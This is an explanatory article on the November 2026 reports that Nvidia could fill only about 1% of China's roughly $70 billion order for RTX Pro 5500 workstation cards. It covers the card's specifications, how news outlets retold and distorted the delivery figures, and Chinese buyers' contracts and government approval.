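# The November 2026 report that Nvidia could fill only 1% of China's $70 billion RTX Pro 5500 order

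## The card, its buyers and the chips China cannot freely buy

On 4 November 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese technology companies had ordered about $70 billion worth of RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards from the American chip designer Nvidia but would receive only about 1% of them over the next few months. Tom's Hardware retold Bloomberg's account the same day in *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*, reporting that demand had run far ahead of Nvidia's planned production.

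The RTX Pro 5500 is a workstation card, a board for the computers that engineers use to run simulations and film studios use to render scenes. Companies do not usually buy such cards by the million. For AI they buy data-center accelerators, which are more expensive chips that work together in large groups. The RTX Pro 5500 is weaker than Nvidia's best accelerators, by an amount that depends on the job, but it is also among the most powerful Nvidia chips that Chinese buyers can still get, as Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) explained.

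### What the chips do

A graphics processor, or GPU, began as a chip for drawing images. Drawing an image means doing the same small calculation for millions of pixels, so a GPU has thousands of simple arithmetic units, called cores, that work at the same time. An ordinary processor has far fewer cores, and they are more complex.

AI needs much the same kind of computation. The language model behind a chatbot is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters. Running the model means multiplying these parameters, arranged in large grids, by numbers that represent the text. Most of these multiplications do not depend on one another, so thousands of cores can do them at the same time. Nvidia's recent chips also contain tensor cores, which are circuits dedicated to multiplying such grids.

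Training builds the model. The computer runs text through the model, compares its prediction of each next word with the actual next word, works out which small change to each parameter would have reduced the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this with more text for weeks or months. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests, and the parameters no longer change. The model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the parameters from its memory again for every token.

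Training needs far more memory per parameter than inference. Inference commonly uses one byte per parameter, so 84 GB of memory can hold at most 84 billion parameters. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, because the chip must also store the latest correction to each parameter and a running record of earlier corrections. The same 84 GB can then hold a model of about 5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. To train a larger model, engineers spread it over many chips that must exchange results at every step, and a slow connection between them leaves expensive hardware idle.

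Inference requires less communication between cards than training does. If a model fits on one card, a company can put a copy on each of a thousand cards and send each user's request to whichever card is free, without the cards exchanging anything. Very large models don't fit on one card even for inference, so the cards that share one must still exchange data.

### Workstation cards and data-center accelerators

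Graphics and workstation cards use GDDR7, memory in separate chips that sit around the processor on the circuit board. Data-center accelerators use HBM (high-bandwidth memory), which consists of thin, stacked layers of memory. The stacks sit right beside the processor and connect to it through thousands of very short wires. HBM is much faster than GDDR7, but it costs more and is harder to make.

The links between chips differ just as much. A workstation card connects to the rest of the computer through PCI Express, the standard slot for plug-in boards. Nvidia's current cards can send about 64 GB per second through it in each direction. Accelerators also have a private connection that Nvidia calls NVLink. The H200, an accelerator from Nvidia's previous generation, can send 450 GB per second over NVLink in each direction, and the newer B300 can send 900. Moving 100 GB from one chip to another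 would take about 1.6 seconds over PCI Express, 0.2 seconds between two H200s and 0.1 seconds between two B300s. A long training run repeats such transfers many thousands of times.

Cooling determines how many chips fit in a room. A workstation card typically has its own fans, with few or no other GPUs in the case. On its page for the RTX Pro 6000 series, the next model up, Nvidia recommends the standard workstation edition for computers with a single GPU and a separate, lower-power edition for machines with up to four. Accelerators usually have no fans. The server cools them with forced air or piped liquid, and one machine can hold eight or more.

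Nvidia offers the RTX Pro 5500 with either air or liquid cooling and designed it for rack-mounted workstations, according to 中华网's *84GB GDDR7！英伟达RTX PRO 5500 Blackwell专业显卡登场* (2026), a Chinese summary of Nvidia's product page. Data centers also use racks, so installing the card there in large numbers is easier than the "workstation" label implies, though it would still lack NVLink.

### The RTX Pro 5500

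Nvidia quietly released the card in mid-September 2026. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7*, knew of no press release or formal announcement, only a product page. That page lists 84 GB of GDDR7 memory with error correction, which catches the occasional flipped bit. It also lists a memory bandwidth of 1,398 GB per second, which is how much data the chip can read from its memory each second. The card draws up to 600 watts.

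Its processor is the GB202, which Nvidia also uses in the GeForce RTX 5090, its top gaming card. The GB202 has 192 processor blocks, and Nvidia enables 170 of them in both products, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gaming takes a backseat as Nvidia overhauls the RTX 5090*. Each block has 128 cores, so both cards have 21,760 cores. The RTX Pro 5000 and RTX Pro 6000 also use the GB202, so all four products draw on the same supply of chips.

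The RTX Pro 5500 has the same processor as the RTX 5090, a gaming card, but Nvidia changed the memory. The RTX Pro 5500 has 84 GB, more than two and a half times the RTX 5090's 32 GB. Nvidia had used that unusual amount once before, on the RTX Pro 6000D, a card it made only for China. The larger memory is slower, with about 22% less bandwidth than the RTX 5090's, which is 1,792 GB per second according to PetaPixel's *Nvidia’s RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell GPU Is Very Powerful and Power-Hungry* (2025).

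It is unclear how Nvidia arrived at 1,398. Bandwidth is the width of the connection to memory, in bits, multiplied by the speed of each wire. PNY, which sells Nvidia's workstation cards, lists a width of 416 bits, as does ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила ускоритель RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Workstation Edition* (2026). Lilly suspected that 416 might be a typing error for 448, and the number of memory chips supports that guess. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Nvidia built a 600 W workstation monster with 84 GB of memory* that the card has 28 chips, which at 3 GB each make 84 GB. Arranged in pairs, with 32 bits to a pair, they also make 448 bits.

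The answer hardly matters for a buyer, but with either connection, Nvidia must be running the memory more slowly than on its RTX 5090 gaming card. Each wire on the RTX 5090 carries 28 gigabits per second. At that speed, the RTX Pro 5500 would reach 1,456 GB per second with the narrower connection and 1,568 with the wider one. Its actual bandwidth is just under 1,400 GB per second, a threshold that US export controls have used.

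The table compares the RTX Pro 5500 with the RTX 5090 and the two accelerators Chinese companies would rather have, the H200 and B300. The H200 and B300 figures are Nvidia's published maximums, and the link speeds are totals for both directions.

| | RTX Pro 5500 | RTX 5090 | H200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Workstation card | Gaming card | Data-center accelerator | Data-center accelerator |
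| Generation | Blackwell | Blackwell | Hopper | Blackwell |
| Memory | 84 GB GDDR7 | 32 GB GDDR7 | 141 GB HBM | 288 GB HBM |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,398 GB/s | 1,792 GB/s | 4,800 GB/s | 8,000 GB/s |
| Fastest link to other chips | PCI Express, 128 GB/s | PCI Express, 128 GB/s | NVLink, 900 GB/s | NVLink, 1,800 GB/s |
| Maximum power | 600 W | 575 W | 700 W | 1,400 W |

Comparing the chips by core count would be misleading. The H200 has 16,896 cores, fewer than the gaming card, but its tensor cores are much more powerful, and its memory can keep them supplied with data.

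A model whose parameters fill 70 GB, for example, fits in the memory of the RTX Pro 5500 but not the RTX 5090. The RTX Pro 5500 must read all 70 GB for each token, so it can produce at most about 20 tokens per second for a single user (1,398 GB/s divided by 70 GB), which is still faster than most people read. The same calculation gives a maximum of about 69 tokens per second for the H200 and 114 for the B300.

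In practice a chip answers many users at once, and each reading of the parameters serves all of them. This helps every chip in the table, but it helps those with more free memory most, because each conversation needs some working memory of its own. After loading the model, the RTX Pro 5500 has only 14 GB left for this, compared with 71 GB on the H200 and 218 GB on the B300. The card's disadvantage is therefore probably larger than the bandwidth figures alone suggest for a model of this size, though it is smaller for a smaller model. Nvidia also lets the owner split the card into two separate halves with 42 GB each, which suits small models well.

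Models like DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, are at the other end. It has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 GB at one byte each, and Chinese companies have since released larger models. Eight RTX Pro 5500 cards have 672 GB of memory in total, which would leave almost none for users' conversations. Five H200s or three B300s would hold the model with room to spare. The model uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for any one token, which greatly reduces the data read from memory, but all of them still have to be stored there. Once a model is split across nine or ten cards, the slow links between the cards also begin to hurt inference.

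Cards like the RTX Pro 5500 are a reasonable choice for a company with many small or medium-sized models to run. Nvidia markets its workstation cards for inference, and its page for the RTX Pro 5000, the next model down, lists running language models among that card's uses. The RTX Pro 5000 has 48 or 72 GB of memory, nearly the same bandwidth as the RTX Pro 5500 and half its power draw. Cards of this class are a bad choice for training a large model, and a company would use them for that mainly because it could not get accelerators.

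### Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin

Nvidia names its chip generations after scientists. Hopper, named after the computer scientist Grace Hopper, dates from 2022. The H200 is a later Hopper chip with more memory than the first ones. Blackwell, named after the mathematician David Blackwell, followed in 2024 and includes the B300, the RTX 5090 and the RTX Pro 5500. The newest generation is Rubin, named after the astronomer Vera Rubin, which uses a faster type of HBM. Nvidia presented it in January 2026 and planned to deliver it in the second half of the year.

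A chip's generation is a poor guide to its power. Hopper was only for data centers, but Blackwell includes everything from gaming cards to the largest accelerators. The RTX Pro 5500, a Blackwell card, is a generation newer than the H200 but has less than a third of its memory bandwidth. A headline about China buying "Blackwell chips" is therefore little help in judging how powerful those chips are. Reuters noted that US rules bar Nvidia from selling Chinese buyers the B300, the Blackwell chip that leading AI companies elsewhere have used for training. US officials review H200 exports case by case and attach conditions to the licences. The RTX Pro 5500 is "export-compliant", meaning that Nvidia can sell it to China without a US licence.

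### The buyers

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent account for about half of the Chinese orders that Reuters counted in October. ByteDance, which owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, uses AI to choose the videos each viewer sees and to run Doubao, one of China's most popular chatbots. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, develops the Qwen language models, offers them through its own apps and rents out computing power through China's largest cloud business. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat and a very large games business, uses AI to place advertisements and to run its chatbot Yuanbao, partly on its own Hunyuan models.

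Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent all train large models, for which the RTX Pro 5500 is badly suited. But they also run inference to answer requests from hundreds of millions of people every day, and they sell cloud computing to other companies. Much of that inference uses models small enough to run on one card or a few, so these companies can use far more RTX Pro 5500s than any workstation maker would need. Washington restricts which Nvidia chips they can buy, and Beijing also restricts their purchases.

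## What was reported, and what the 1% measures

The 1% is the share of the ordered cards that Chinese companies expected to receive between early November 2026 and early March 2027. Many headlines left out this period, which made it look as if 1% was all Nvidia would ever supply. Nvidia did not plan to start commercial deliveries until the first quarter of 2027, so it would have filled only a tiny share of almost any large order by March. Estimates for all of 2027 are much higher but vary widely.

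### The original reports

The figures come from The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg. Most other articles about the order retell one or more of their reports.

The first report came on 27 September 2026, about two weeks after the RTX Pro 5500 appeared on Nvidia's website. The Information, a subscription technology news site, reported that Nvidia planned about 500,000 of the cards a quarter for China. Nvidia may have made that plan before it knew how many cards Chinese companies would ask for.

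Reuters reported the first figures for the size of the orders on 20 October, citing three people who asked for anonymity. All three said Nvidia had told customers and partners that it could not guarantee to fill the orders. Two said ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had together ordered more than 3 million cards, and two gave the price as about $11,400 each, which puts the three companies' orders at more than $35 billion. Two also said orders from all customers in China had passed 6 million cards.

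The supply figures in the same article have weaker support. One person said Nvidia had told partners they might receive only 5% to 10% of what they had requested. Another said Nvidia had indicated it could make no more than 3 million of the cards worldwide in 2027. The article gives no date for the 5% to 10% figure, so it is hard to compare with anything else.

The reliability of these numbers depends partly on where the three people work. Someone at a company that buys from Nvidia, or that builds and sells its cards, would know how many cards that company had requested and what Nvidia had told it to expect. Nvidia can add up its own orders for all of China, but an outsider has to combine figures from several companies, and could count the same cards twice if a buyer requested them from two distributors. The limit of 3 million is also second-hand, unless the person who gave it works at Nvidia.

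Bloomberg's report of 4 November is behind a paywall, so most readers know it through retellings. Europa Press' *Nvidia solo será capaz de cubrir el 1% de la demanda* (2026) is one of the more detailed. In that account, Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and other companies with AI and cloud businesses ordered about 6 million cards for $70 billion. They expected to receive 1% of the order, a few tens of thousands of cards, over the next four months. Bloomberg attributed this to people familiar with the matter, and the retellings do not give the number of sources.

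Bloomberg's 1% is therefore what the buyers' side expects for a fixed period. The 5% to 10% comes from a warning that Nvidia reportedly gave its partners, with no period specified, so both figures could be accurate.

Bloomberg and Reuters both reported a total of 6 million cards, but their reports may not be independent. They may have spoken to some of the same people, and after 20 October anyone in the industry could have repeated the published figure to a reporter.

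### What changed in the retelling

Some sites altered the figures when they repeated them. The most misleading error made the order appear to have doubled when it had hardly grown. The October total for all of China was already more than 6 million cards, or more than $68 billion at $11,400 each. On 4 November Tom's Hardware wrote that the amount had risen to $70 billion from the $35 billion in earlier reports, but the $35 billion covered only ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent.

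Tom's Hardware also described the $35 billion as money that Chinese companies had spent. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*, wrote that the three companies were paying about $11,400 per card. Reuters was more careful, writing that the orders had a "potential combined value" of more than $35 billion. Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026), a retelling of the Bloomberg article, likewise describes the $70 billion as potential demand that Nvidia has not yet turned into revenue.

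Some reports stated the supply figures with more certainty than the evidence supported. 凤凰网's *英伟达从字节、阿里和腾讯获得价值350亿美元芯片订单* (2026), an article that a user uploaded to the Chinese news portal, presents the 3 million cards as a limit that Nvidia had announced, but the figure came from one unnamed person. 권 (2026) wrote in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* that Nvidia had notified some customers it could supply only 5% to 10% of their requests, but the original source had said only that partners "might" receive so little.

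Headlines usually left out the four-month period. Tom's Hardware wrote in its headline that Nvidia "can only fulfill 1%" of the order, although it explained in the article that this applies to the next few months. Radar Digital also left the period out of its headline, while Europa Press kept it. The omission may have started at Bloomberg, since the web address of its article also gives the 1% without a time period. The Russian site 3DNews also covered the story.

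Two weeks before its 1% headline, Tom's Hardware warned in the headline of *China’s tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* that Nvidia could fill only 10% of the orders. The 10% was the top of an undated range and the 1% covered four months, so a reader who saw only the headlines would be wrong to conclude that Nvidia had cut its deliveries to China by nine-tenths in two weeks. Nothing in the two reports indicates that the outlook for 2027 had worsened between them.

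None of these retellings is independent evidence for the figures. Stan says her outlet, The Next Web, had not verified what Reuters reported.

### What Nvidia and the buyers confirmed

Nvidia has not publicly confirmed the orders or the delivery figures. According to Europa Press, its spokesperson declined to comment on shipment numbers but told Bloomberg that outdated US export controls and China's limits on American imports were restricting US companies. The US export controls do not explain the shortfall, because the RTX Pro 5500 complies with them.

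Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance did not respond to Bloomberg's requests for comment, Radar Digital reported. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, declined to comment to Reuters, according to Stan.

The firmest evidence of an actual purchase comes from a much smaller buyer. Tansun Technology, a company listed on the Shenzhen stock exchange, disclosed on 13 October that it had decided to buy 20,000 RTX Pro 5500 cards. It warned that tight supply and foreign technology restrictions could delay or reduce the delivery, as 권 reported. This disclosure is better evidence than an anonymous remark because a listed company answers to its shareholders and the exchange for what it publishes. But at $11,400 each, the cards would cost about $228 million, or about 0.3% of the reported total, so the disclosure does little to confirm the rest.

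Tansun's warning to its shareholders about deliveries supports the reports of a shortage. Tansun issued it a week before Reuters published Nvidia's warning to its partners, so it was not simply a reaction to that article.

The price is also unofficial. On 21 October Nvidia's product page still listed the card as "coming soon" with no public price, and 凤凰网 describes the $11,400 as a pre-order price. Bloomberg's figures of $70 billion and 6 million cards imply a similar price of about $11,700 each, and the difference means little because the numbers are rounded. Large buyers often negotiate their own prices, so the true average could be somewhat lower or higher.

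### When the cards are due

Nvidia told customers to expect early samples in December 2026 and commercial deliveries from the first quarter of 2027, according to Stan's account of the Reuters report. Customers usually use such samples to test a product before installing it in large numbers.

Bloomberg's sources gave expected quantities for the same months, Europa Press reported: several thousand cards by the end of 2026 and tens of thousands around February 2027. The two schedules are consistent, since several thousand cards would be a generous supply of samples for a dozen or so companies, and the larger batch would arrive after commercial deliveries had begun.

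The 1% covers the four months from about 4 November to 4 March. Commercial deliveries could begin on 1 January at the earliest, so nearly half of that period fell before Nvidia planned to ship in volume. The rest covers the first weeks of production for a new card, when output is usually lowest. The figure is useful to a company that needs computing power this winter, but it gives almost no information about how many cards Nvidia can make in a normal month.

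Bloomberg's sources expected the pace to increase. Europa Press mentions an estimate of 700,000 cards by the end of 2027, which assumes that Nvidia raises production and could still change with its capacity. If 60,000 cards arrive by early March, the other 640,000 would have to arrive over the following ten months, or 64,000 a month, compared with an average of 15,000 a month over the first four.

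### Calculating the fill rate

The fill rate is the number of cards delivered by a given date divided by the number ordered. For Bloomberg's period, this is about 60,000 divided by 6 million, or 1%. The result is approximate because the sources spoke of "some tens of thousands" of cards. The fill rate would be 0.7% if the true number were 40,000, and 1.3% if it were 80,000.

The table shows the same calculation for each estimate published by early November, assuming an order of 6 million cards at $11,400 each.

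| Estimate | Original report | Cards | Share of the order | Value | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Chinese orders | Reuters, Bloomberg | 6 million | 100% | $68 billion | None given |
| First deliveries to China | Bloomberg | 60,000 | 1% | $0.7 billion | Early March 2027 |
| Nvidia's warning to partners | Reuters | 300,000 to 600,000 | 5% to 10% | $3.4 billion to $6.8 billion | None given |
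| One buyer's projection | Bloomberg | 700,000 | Just under 12% | $8 billion | End of 2027 |
| Nvidia's September plan for China | The Information | 2 million (500,000 a quarter) | 33% | $23 billion | After four full quarters |
| Nvidia's maximum world output in 2027 | Reuters | 3 million | 50%, if China got every card | $34 billion | End of 2027 |

The range for Nvidia's warning is calculated as if the warning applied equally to the whole Chinese order. 凤凰网 points out that the source was describing what partners might be allocated, which is not necessarily the share each company will get. Nvidia may favour some partners over others, and partners may do the same with their customers.

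The 1% is an average across all buyers, so some could receive a larger share of their order than others. If Nvidia delivers 60,000 cards by March and divides them in proportion to the orders, Tansun would receive 200 of the 20,000 it ordered. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, which placed about half of the orders, would receive about 30,000 cards between them. If Nvidia instead filled Tansun's whole order, Tansun would take a third of the cards and everyone else would receive about 0.7% of what they ordered. None of the reports explains how Nvidia will divide the first deliveries.

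The estimates also imply very different waits. At 60,000 cards every four months, filling the order would take 33 years, which nobody expects. It would take three years at 500,000 a quarter, and two years at 3 million a year if every card went to China. Under the projection of 700,000 by the end of 2027, 5.3 million cards would remain. Delivering those at 64,000 a month would take almost seven more years, and the buyers would probably want a newer generation of chip long before then.

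### Whose deliveries the 700,000 covers

The retellings differ on where the 700,000 figure comes from. Europa Press calls it an estimate of shipments up to the end of 2027. Radar Digital adds that it is an internal projection from one of the main buyers, and compares it with the 6 million cards that Chinese companies ordered in total. Neither makes it completely clear whether the buyer was projecting deliveries to all of China or only to itself.

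The projection of 700,000 cards probably covers all of China. Both sites discuss it together with the total order, and Radar Digital's comparison would make little sense if it were for one company. It is also close to the top of the range that Nvidia reportedly gave its partners. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent together ordered a little over 3 million cards, or about 1 million each on average. If all 700,000 were for one company, a company that had ordered 1 million would receive 70% of its order. Even one that had ordered 2 million would receive 35%, and Nvidia had reportedly warned its partners to expect 10% at most.

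One argument supports the other reading. If Nvidia kept to its September plan and delivered 2 million cards to China in 2027, a large buyer could plausibly receive 700,000 of them. The shortage Bloomberg's sources described would then be much milder than the headlines suggested. This reading is less likely because it requires Nvidia's warning of 5% to 10% to be wrong or to refer to only part of the year, but the published accounts do not rule it out.

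If the projection covers all of China, the 700,000 is one company's estimate of a national total more than a year ahead. That makes it less reliable, because the company knows only its own agreements with Nvidia and has to guess at those of its competitors.

### Which estimates can all be true

Most of the figures from Reuters and Bloomberg fit a single delivery schedule. Nvidia could deliver 60,000 cards by early March, reach 300,000 to 600,000 later in the year and reach 700,000 by the end of 2027. That total is slightly more than 10% of the order, but the excess is small for such rough estimates, and Bloomberg's sources expected Nvidia to increase production.

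The maximum of 3 million cards does not contradict this schedule. If Nvidia made all 3 million and sent 700,000 to China, it would have 2.3 million left for the rest of the world, which would be a lot, since AI companies outside China can generally buy Nvidia's accelerators instead. But Nvidia may well make far fewer cards, since the source gave 3 million as the most it could make. It may also send China more than the buyer projected.

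The September plan conflicts more directly with the buyer's projection. At 500,000 cards a quarter, Nvidia would deliver 700,000 in a little over four months and nearly three times that many by the end of 2027. One possible explanation is that Nvidia reduced its plan between September and November, when it was also short of manufacturing capacity for other products. Another is that it expects to reach 500,000 a quarter only towards the end of 2027, after several slower quarters.

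One of the two figures may also be wrong. Production plans for a new product tend to be too high because they often assume that production will go smoothly. A customer's projection may be too low, since a customer that has just heard a warning about shortages has good reason to plan for few cards.

The reports are fairly conclusive about the months up to March 2027, since two newsrooms described similar schedules and a listed company warned its shareholders of delays. For the end of 2027, they are consistent with Nvidia having filled anywhere from about 5% to about half of the November order. Filling half would require Nvidia to make as many cards as it can and send nearly all of them to China, so a result in the lower part of the range seems more likely.

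### The figures in December

In a follow-up on 2 December, The Information reported larger numbers for both demand and supply. Chinese orders had passed 10 million cards, and Nvidia planned to make 6 million over the next one to two years, according to a Korean account of the report, *中, 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU 대량 확보* (정, 2026).

This time the orders do seem to have grown, because the October figure of more than 6 million cards also covered all of China. The increase is about 4 million cards in six weeks, before Nvidia was due to begin commercial deliveries. At $11,400 each, 10 million cards would be worth $114 billion. It is uncertain how much of the increase is real need, because companies that expect rationing often ask for more than they want.

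A larger order lowers the fill rate even if Nvidia delivers the same number of cards. The first 60,000 cards are 0.6% of a 10 million card order, and the 700,000 are 7%. A journalist could accurately report that the fill rate had fallen by 40% since November, although no buyer would be receiving fewer cards. The number of cards delivered is a more reliable guide to the shortage than the percentage.

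In October, one of the Reuters sources had described a limit of 3 million cards a year. The new plan to make 6 million cards matches that limit if Nvidia makes them over two years, but is twice the limit if Nvidia makes them all in one. The two-year schedule is the simpler explanation because it requires no change of plan.

Even if all 6 million cards went to China, they would fill only 60% of the orders. The plan is still far larger than the buyer's November projection. At 3 million cards a year, the 700,000 the buyer expected China to receive by the end of 2027 would be less than a quarter of one year's output. The Information's September report had implied that China would get about two-thirds, or 2 million out of 3 million.

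정 calculates that Nvidia would earn $66 billion if it sold the 6 million cards it plans to make for all its customers at $11,000 each. The similar figure in the November headlines, $70 billion, was the value of the cards that Chinese companies alone had ordered by early November.

Some cards seem to have reached Chinese buyers by the start of December. 정 reported on 3 December that ByteDance and other companies had connected large numbers of them in early tests. The article's headline describes Chinese companies as having secured the cards in bulk, but the article gives a figure only for orders, not for deliveries. According to Bloomberg's sources, the first several thousand cards were due by the end of December.

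## What the $70 billion order is, and why it was placed

The $70 billion is mostly the value of cards that Chinese companies have asked for. Signed contracts are known to account for only a small part of it, and no large buyer has publicly confirmed paying a deposit. The companies asked for so many cards partly because they had few other ways to get Nvidia chips. They also had reason to expect rationing, which encourages buyers to ask for more than they need. Real demand is therefore probably below 6 million cards, but it is hard to tell by how much.

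### Four meanings of "order"

A company that has "ordered" cards may have done any of four things, and they commit it to very different degrees.

| Kind of order | What the buyer has done | What it risks by naming too high a number | Evidence for the RTX Pro 5500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase plan | Told a ministry or supplier how many cards it wants | Little or nothing | Chinese companies' answers to their government in September |
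| Request | Asked Nvidia or a distributor to supply a certain number | Little, if it can withdraw the request | Probably most of the 6 million cards |
| Signed contract | Agreed to pay for the cards when they are ready | Penalties for backing out | Two listed companies |
| Paid deposit | Handed over part of the price | Losing the deposit | Both contracts require one, but neither company has confirmed paying it |

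The October reporting best fits an order made up of requests. Reuters reported that partners might receive 5% to 10% of the "quantities requested", which Nvidia would not guarantee to supply. The buyers could still have signed contracts, because a contract can excuse the seller for not delivering the cards. But the published accounts don't mention contracts or deposits for ByteDance, Alibaba or Tencent.

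### Tansun's contract

The best-documented buyer is Tansun Technology, which sells software and consulting to Chinese banks. It announced on 9 October that it had agreed to buy 20,000 RTX Pro 5500 cards. Its shares rose 12.38% that day, according to Yicai Global's *Tansun Surges on News of Deal to Purchase 20,000 Nvidia GPUs* (2026), although the company had given no price.

Four days later Tansun (天阳科技) filed a notice with the Shenzhen stock exchange. The notice, *关于签订日常经营合同的公告* (2026), describes a signed sales contract with a seller that Tansun calls only "Company X", citing commercial secrecy. The seller is almost certainly not Nvidia, because the contract refers separately to the original manufacturer. In that case, Nvidia has made no commitment to Tansun.

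Tansun must make a prepayment once the contract takes effect. It then pays for each batch in full after inspecting the cards and before the seller ships them. The prepayment counts towards the last batch. The notice doesn't include the price, the size of the prepayment or the delivery dates.

The contract is much stricter on Tansun than on the seller. If Tansun pays more than 30 days late, the seller can cancel the contract and keep the prepayment. If Tansun refuses the cards, it owes a penalty and compensation. The seller owes a penalty for late delivery unless it can show that the manufacturer caused the delay. If the manufacturer's problems make delivery impossible, the contract ends and the seller owes Tansun only a refund.

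In effect, Tansun has bought a place in a queue and promised to pay for whatever arrives. It warned shareholders of delays and shortfalls, and said the seller might not be liable for them.

Tansun could not pay for all the cards at once from its own funds. 财联社's *A股公司购买2万张英伟达GPU，最新回应* (2026) reported that it had about 508 million yuan ($75 million) in cash at the end of June and estimated the purchase at more than 2 billion yuan. 第一财经's *豪购2万张英伟达GPU，300872，股价大涨* (2026) estimated 1.6 to 2.4 billion yuan, based on the prices of similar cards. Tansun plans to combine its own money with bank credit and leasing, in which a finance company buys the equipment and rents it to the user. It told shareholders that the long delivery period would give it time to raise the money.

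Tansun had already made a larger commitment in May, when it agreed to fund 3.5 to 4 billion yuan of equipment for a project that rents out computing power, according to 证券时报's *天阳科技拟采购2万张英伟达GPU产品*. Tansun wants the rental business to become its second source of growth. In its notice, it describes the RTX Pro 5500 as a card for running AI applications, rendering and simulation, mainly for customers in media, health care, education and research.

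### Yoozoo's larger contract

The game publisher Yoozoo disclosed a bigger purchase on 3 November, the day before Bloomberg's report. One of its subsidiaries had signed a contract worth 4.225 billion yuan (about $630 million) for GPUs listed in the filing as "PRO5500 (PCIe)". Yoozoo didn't disclose the number of cards, but at 第一财经's estimated price of 80,000 to 120,000 yuan each, the contract would cover about 35,000 to 53,000.

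The terms resemble Tansun's. Yoozoo prepays part of the price and pays the rest for each batch when the cards are ready for collection. The supplier can postpone delivery if the manufacturer does, and the price may change if the manufacturer or a supplier further up the chain changes its own, according to 金融界's *游族网络全资子公司签订42.25亿元GPU采购合同* (2026), an AI-written summary of the filing.

The contract is also worth three times Yoozoo's 2025 revenue, according to a ChinaTechNews article, *A Chinese Gaming Giant Has Less Than $165 Million in Cash* (2026). Yoozoo had 1.179 billion yuan in cash at the end of September, enough for little more than a quarter of the price. It gets more than 99% of its revenue from games, although it has recently bought stakes in two Chinese GPU developers. Like Tansun, it is counting on bank credit, leasing and delivery in batches.

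The two contracts cover about 55,000 to 73,000 cards in total, or roughly 1% of the reported 6 million. By coincidence, all Chinese buyers together expected to receive about that many by early March 2027. Even if all the first deliveries went to Tansun and Yoozoo, they might not fill both contracts.

Even a paid deposit doesn't guarantee delivery. 东方财富网's *42.25亿元GPU采购 游族网络大动作* (2026) compares Yoozoo's contract with that of Maixinlin, another listed Chinese company. Maixinlin agreed in June to buy 890 million yuan of AI servers from an unnamed supplier and paid a deposit of about 267 million yuan. It had received no servers by the agreed date of 31 October. The case shows the risk of prepaying a supplier whose finances outside investors cannot check, but it is not evidence about the RTX Pro 5500's supply because the contract predates the card.

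Maixinlin paid a deposit of 30% of the price. If every buyer of the RTX Pro 5500 had paid the same share, deposits would have totaled about $21 billion. Payments that large would have been major news, but the reports don't mention them, which is another reason to think that most of the order consists of requests.

### Why the buyers changed their minds

A year earlier, Nvidia could hardly interest the same companies in the RTX Pro 6000D, which Reuters calls the RTX 6000D. They thought it was too expensive for what it could do. That card came out in mid-2025 and also met the US export rules, and 권 describes its performance as similar to the RTX Pro 5500's.

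Reuters reported in September 2025 that the earlier card cost about 50,000 yuan, then around $7,000. The RTX Pro 5500 costs about $11,400, over 60% more. Since the companies turned down a similar card at the lower price, the rush probably came from a change in their situation rather than from the new card's quality.

In 2025 the companies held off on buying weaker chips because they hoped Washington would let Nvidia sell more powerful ones to China. Two of Reuters' sources said that hope faded as the restrictions stayed in place and computing power remained scarce, according to Stan. All three sources said the companies wanted the RTX Pro 5500 mainly for inference.

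Nvidia stopped making the older RTX Pro 6000D, and its price in China has reportedly doubled since then, 권 writes. A resale price is better evidence of demand than a request because buyers have to pay it. But a few thousand desperate buyers could double the price of a discontinued card, so the increase is weak evidence that China needs millions of new ones.

The Chinese government had changed its position too. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D. Before the instruction, some companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of the cards. The weak sales of 2025 are therefore an unreliable measure of Chinese demand, since some companies that wanted the card could not buy it.

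### Beijing's approval

A year later a different government body, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which oversees China's technology industry, asked companies how many RTX Pro 5500 cards they planned to buy and what they would use them for. It told some of them that it intended to approve the purchases. These details come from The Information's report of 27 September, as retold in *China reportedly may let Alibaba and ByteDance buy new Nvidia chips* (2026) on ChinaTechNews. The Information cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report. ByteDance and Alibaba were among the companies that MIIT asked, according to The News International's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to purchase new Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* (2026).

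Companies reportedly had until 30 September to place their orders, about two weeks after the card appeared on Nvidia's website. They had to decide how many cards to order before Nvidia had published a price or delivered a sample. A company could reasonably order a large number, since asking for more later might mean going to the back of the queue or applying to the ministry again.

The ministry's questions could also have led companies to ask for fewer cards than they wanted. China wants its technology companies to buy Chinese-made chips, and a company that asked for a million Nvidia cards might worry about appearing uncooperative. Without the companies' answers, it is impossible to know which consideration mattered more.

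It is unclear whether formal approval followed, as there is no mention of it in accounts of the October and November reports. In November, Nvidia's spokesperson was still complaining about China's limits on American imports, but did not tie the complaint to this card.

The companies have nevertheless acted as if they had permission. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent placed very large orders within weeks of the ministry's signal, which they probably would not have done against its wishes. Tansun and Yoozoo warned shareholders about foreign technology controls, but neither listed a refusal by Beijing among the specific risks. By early December ByteDance and other companies had reportedly connected some of the cards in tests. MIIT most likely approved the purchases privately or let them go ahead without a formal decision.

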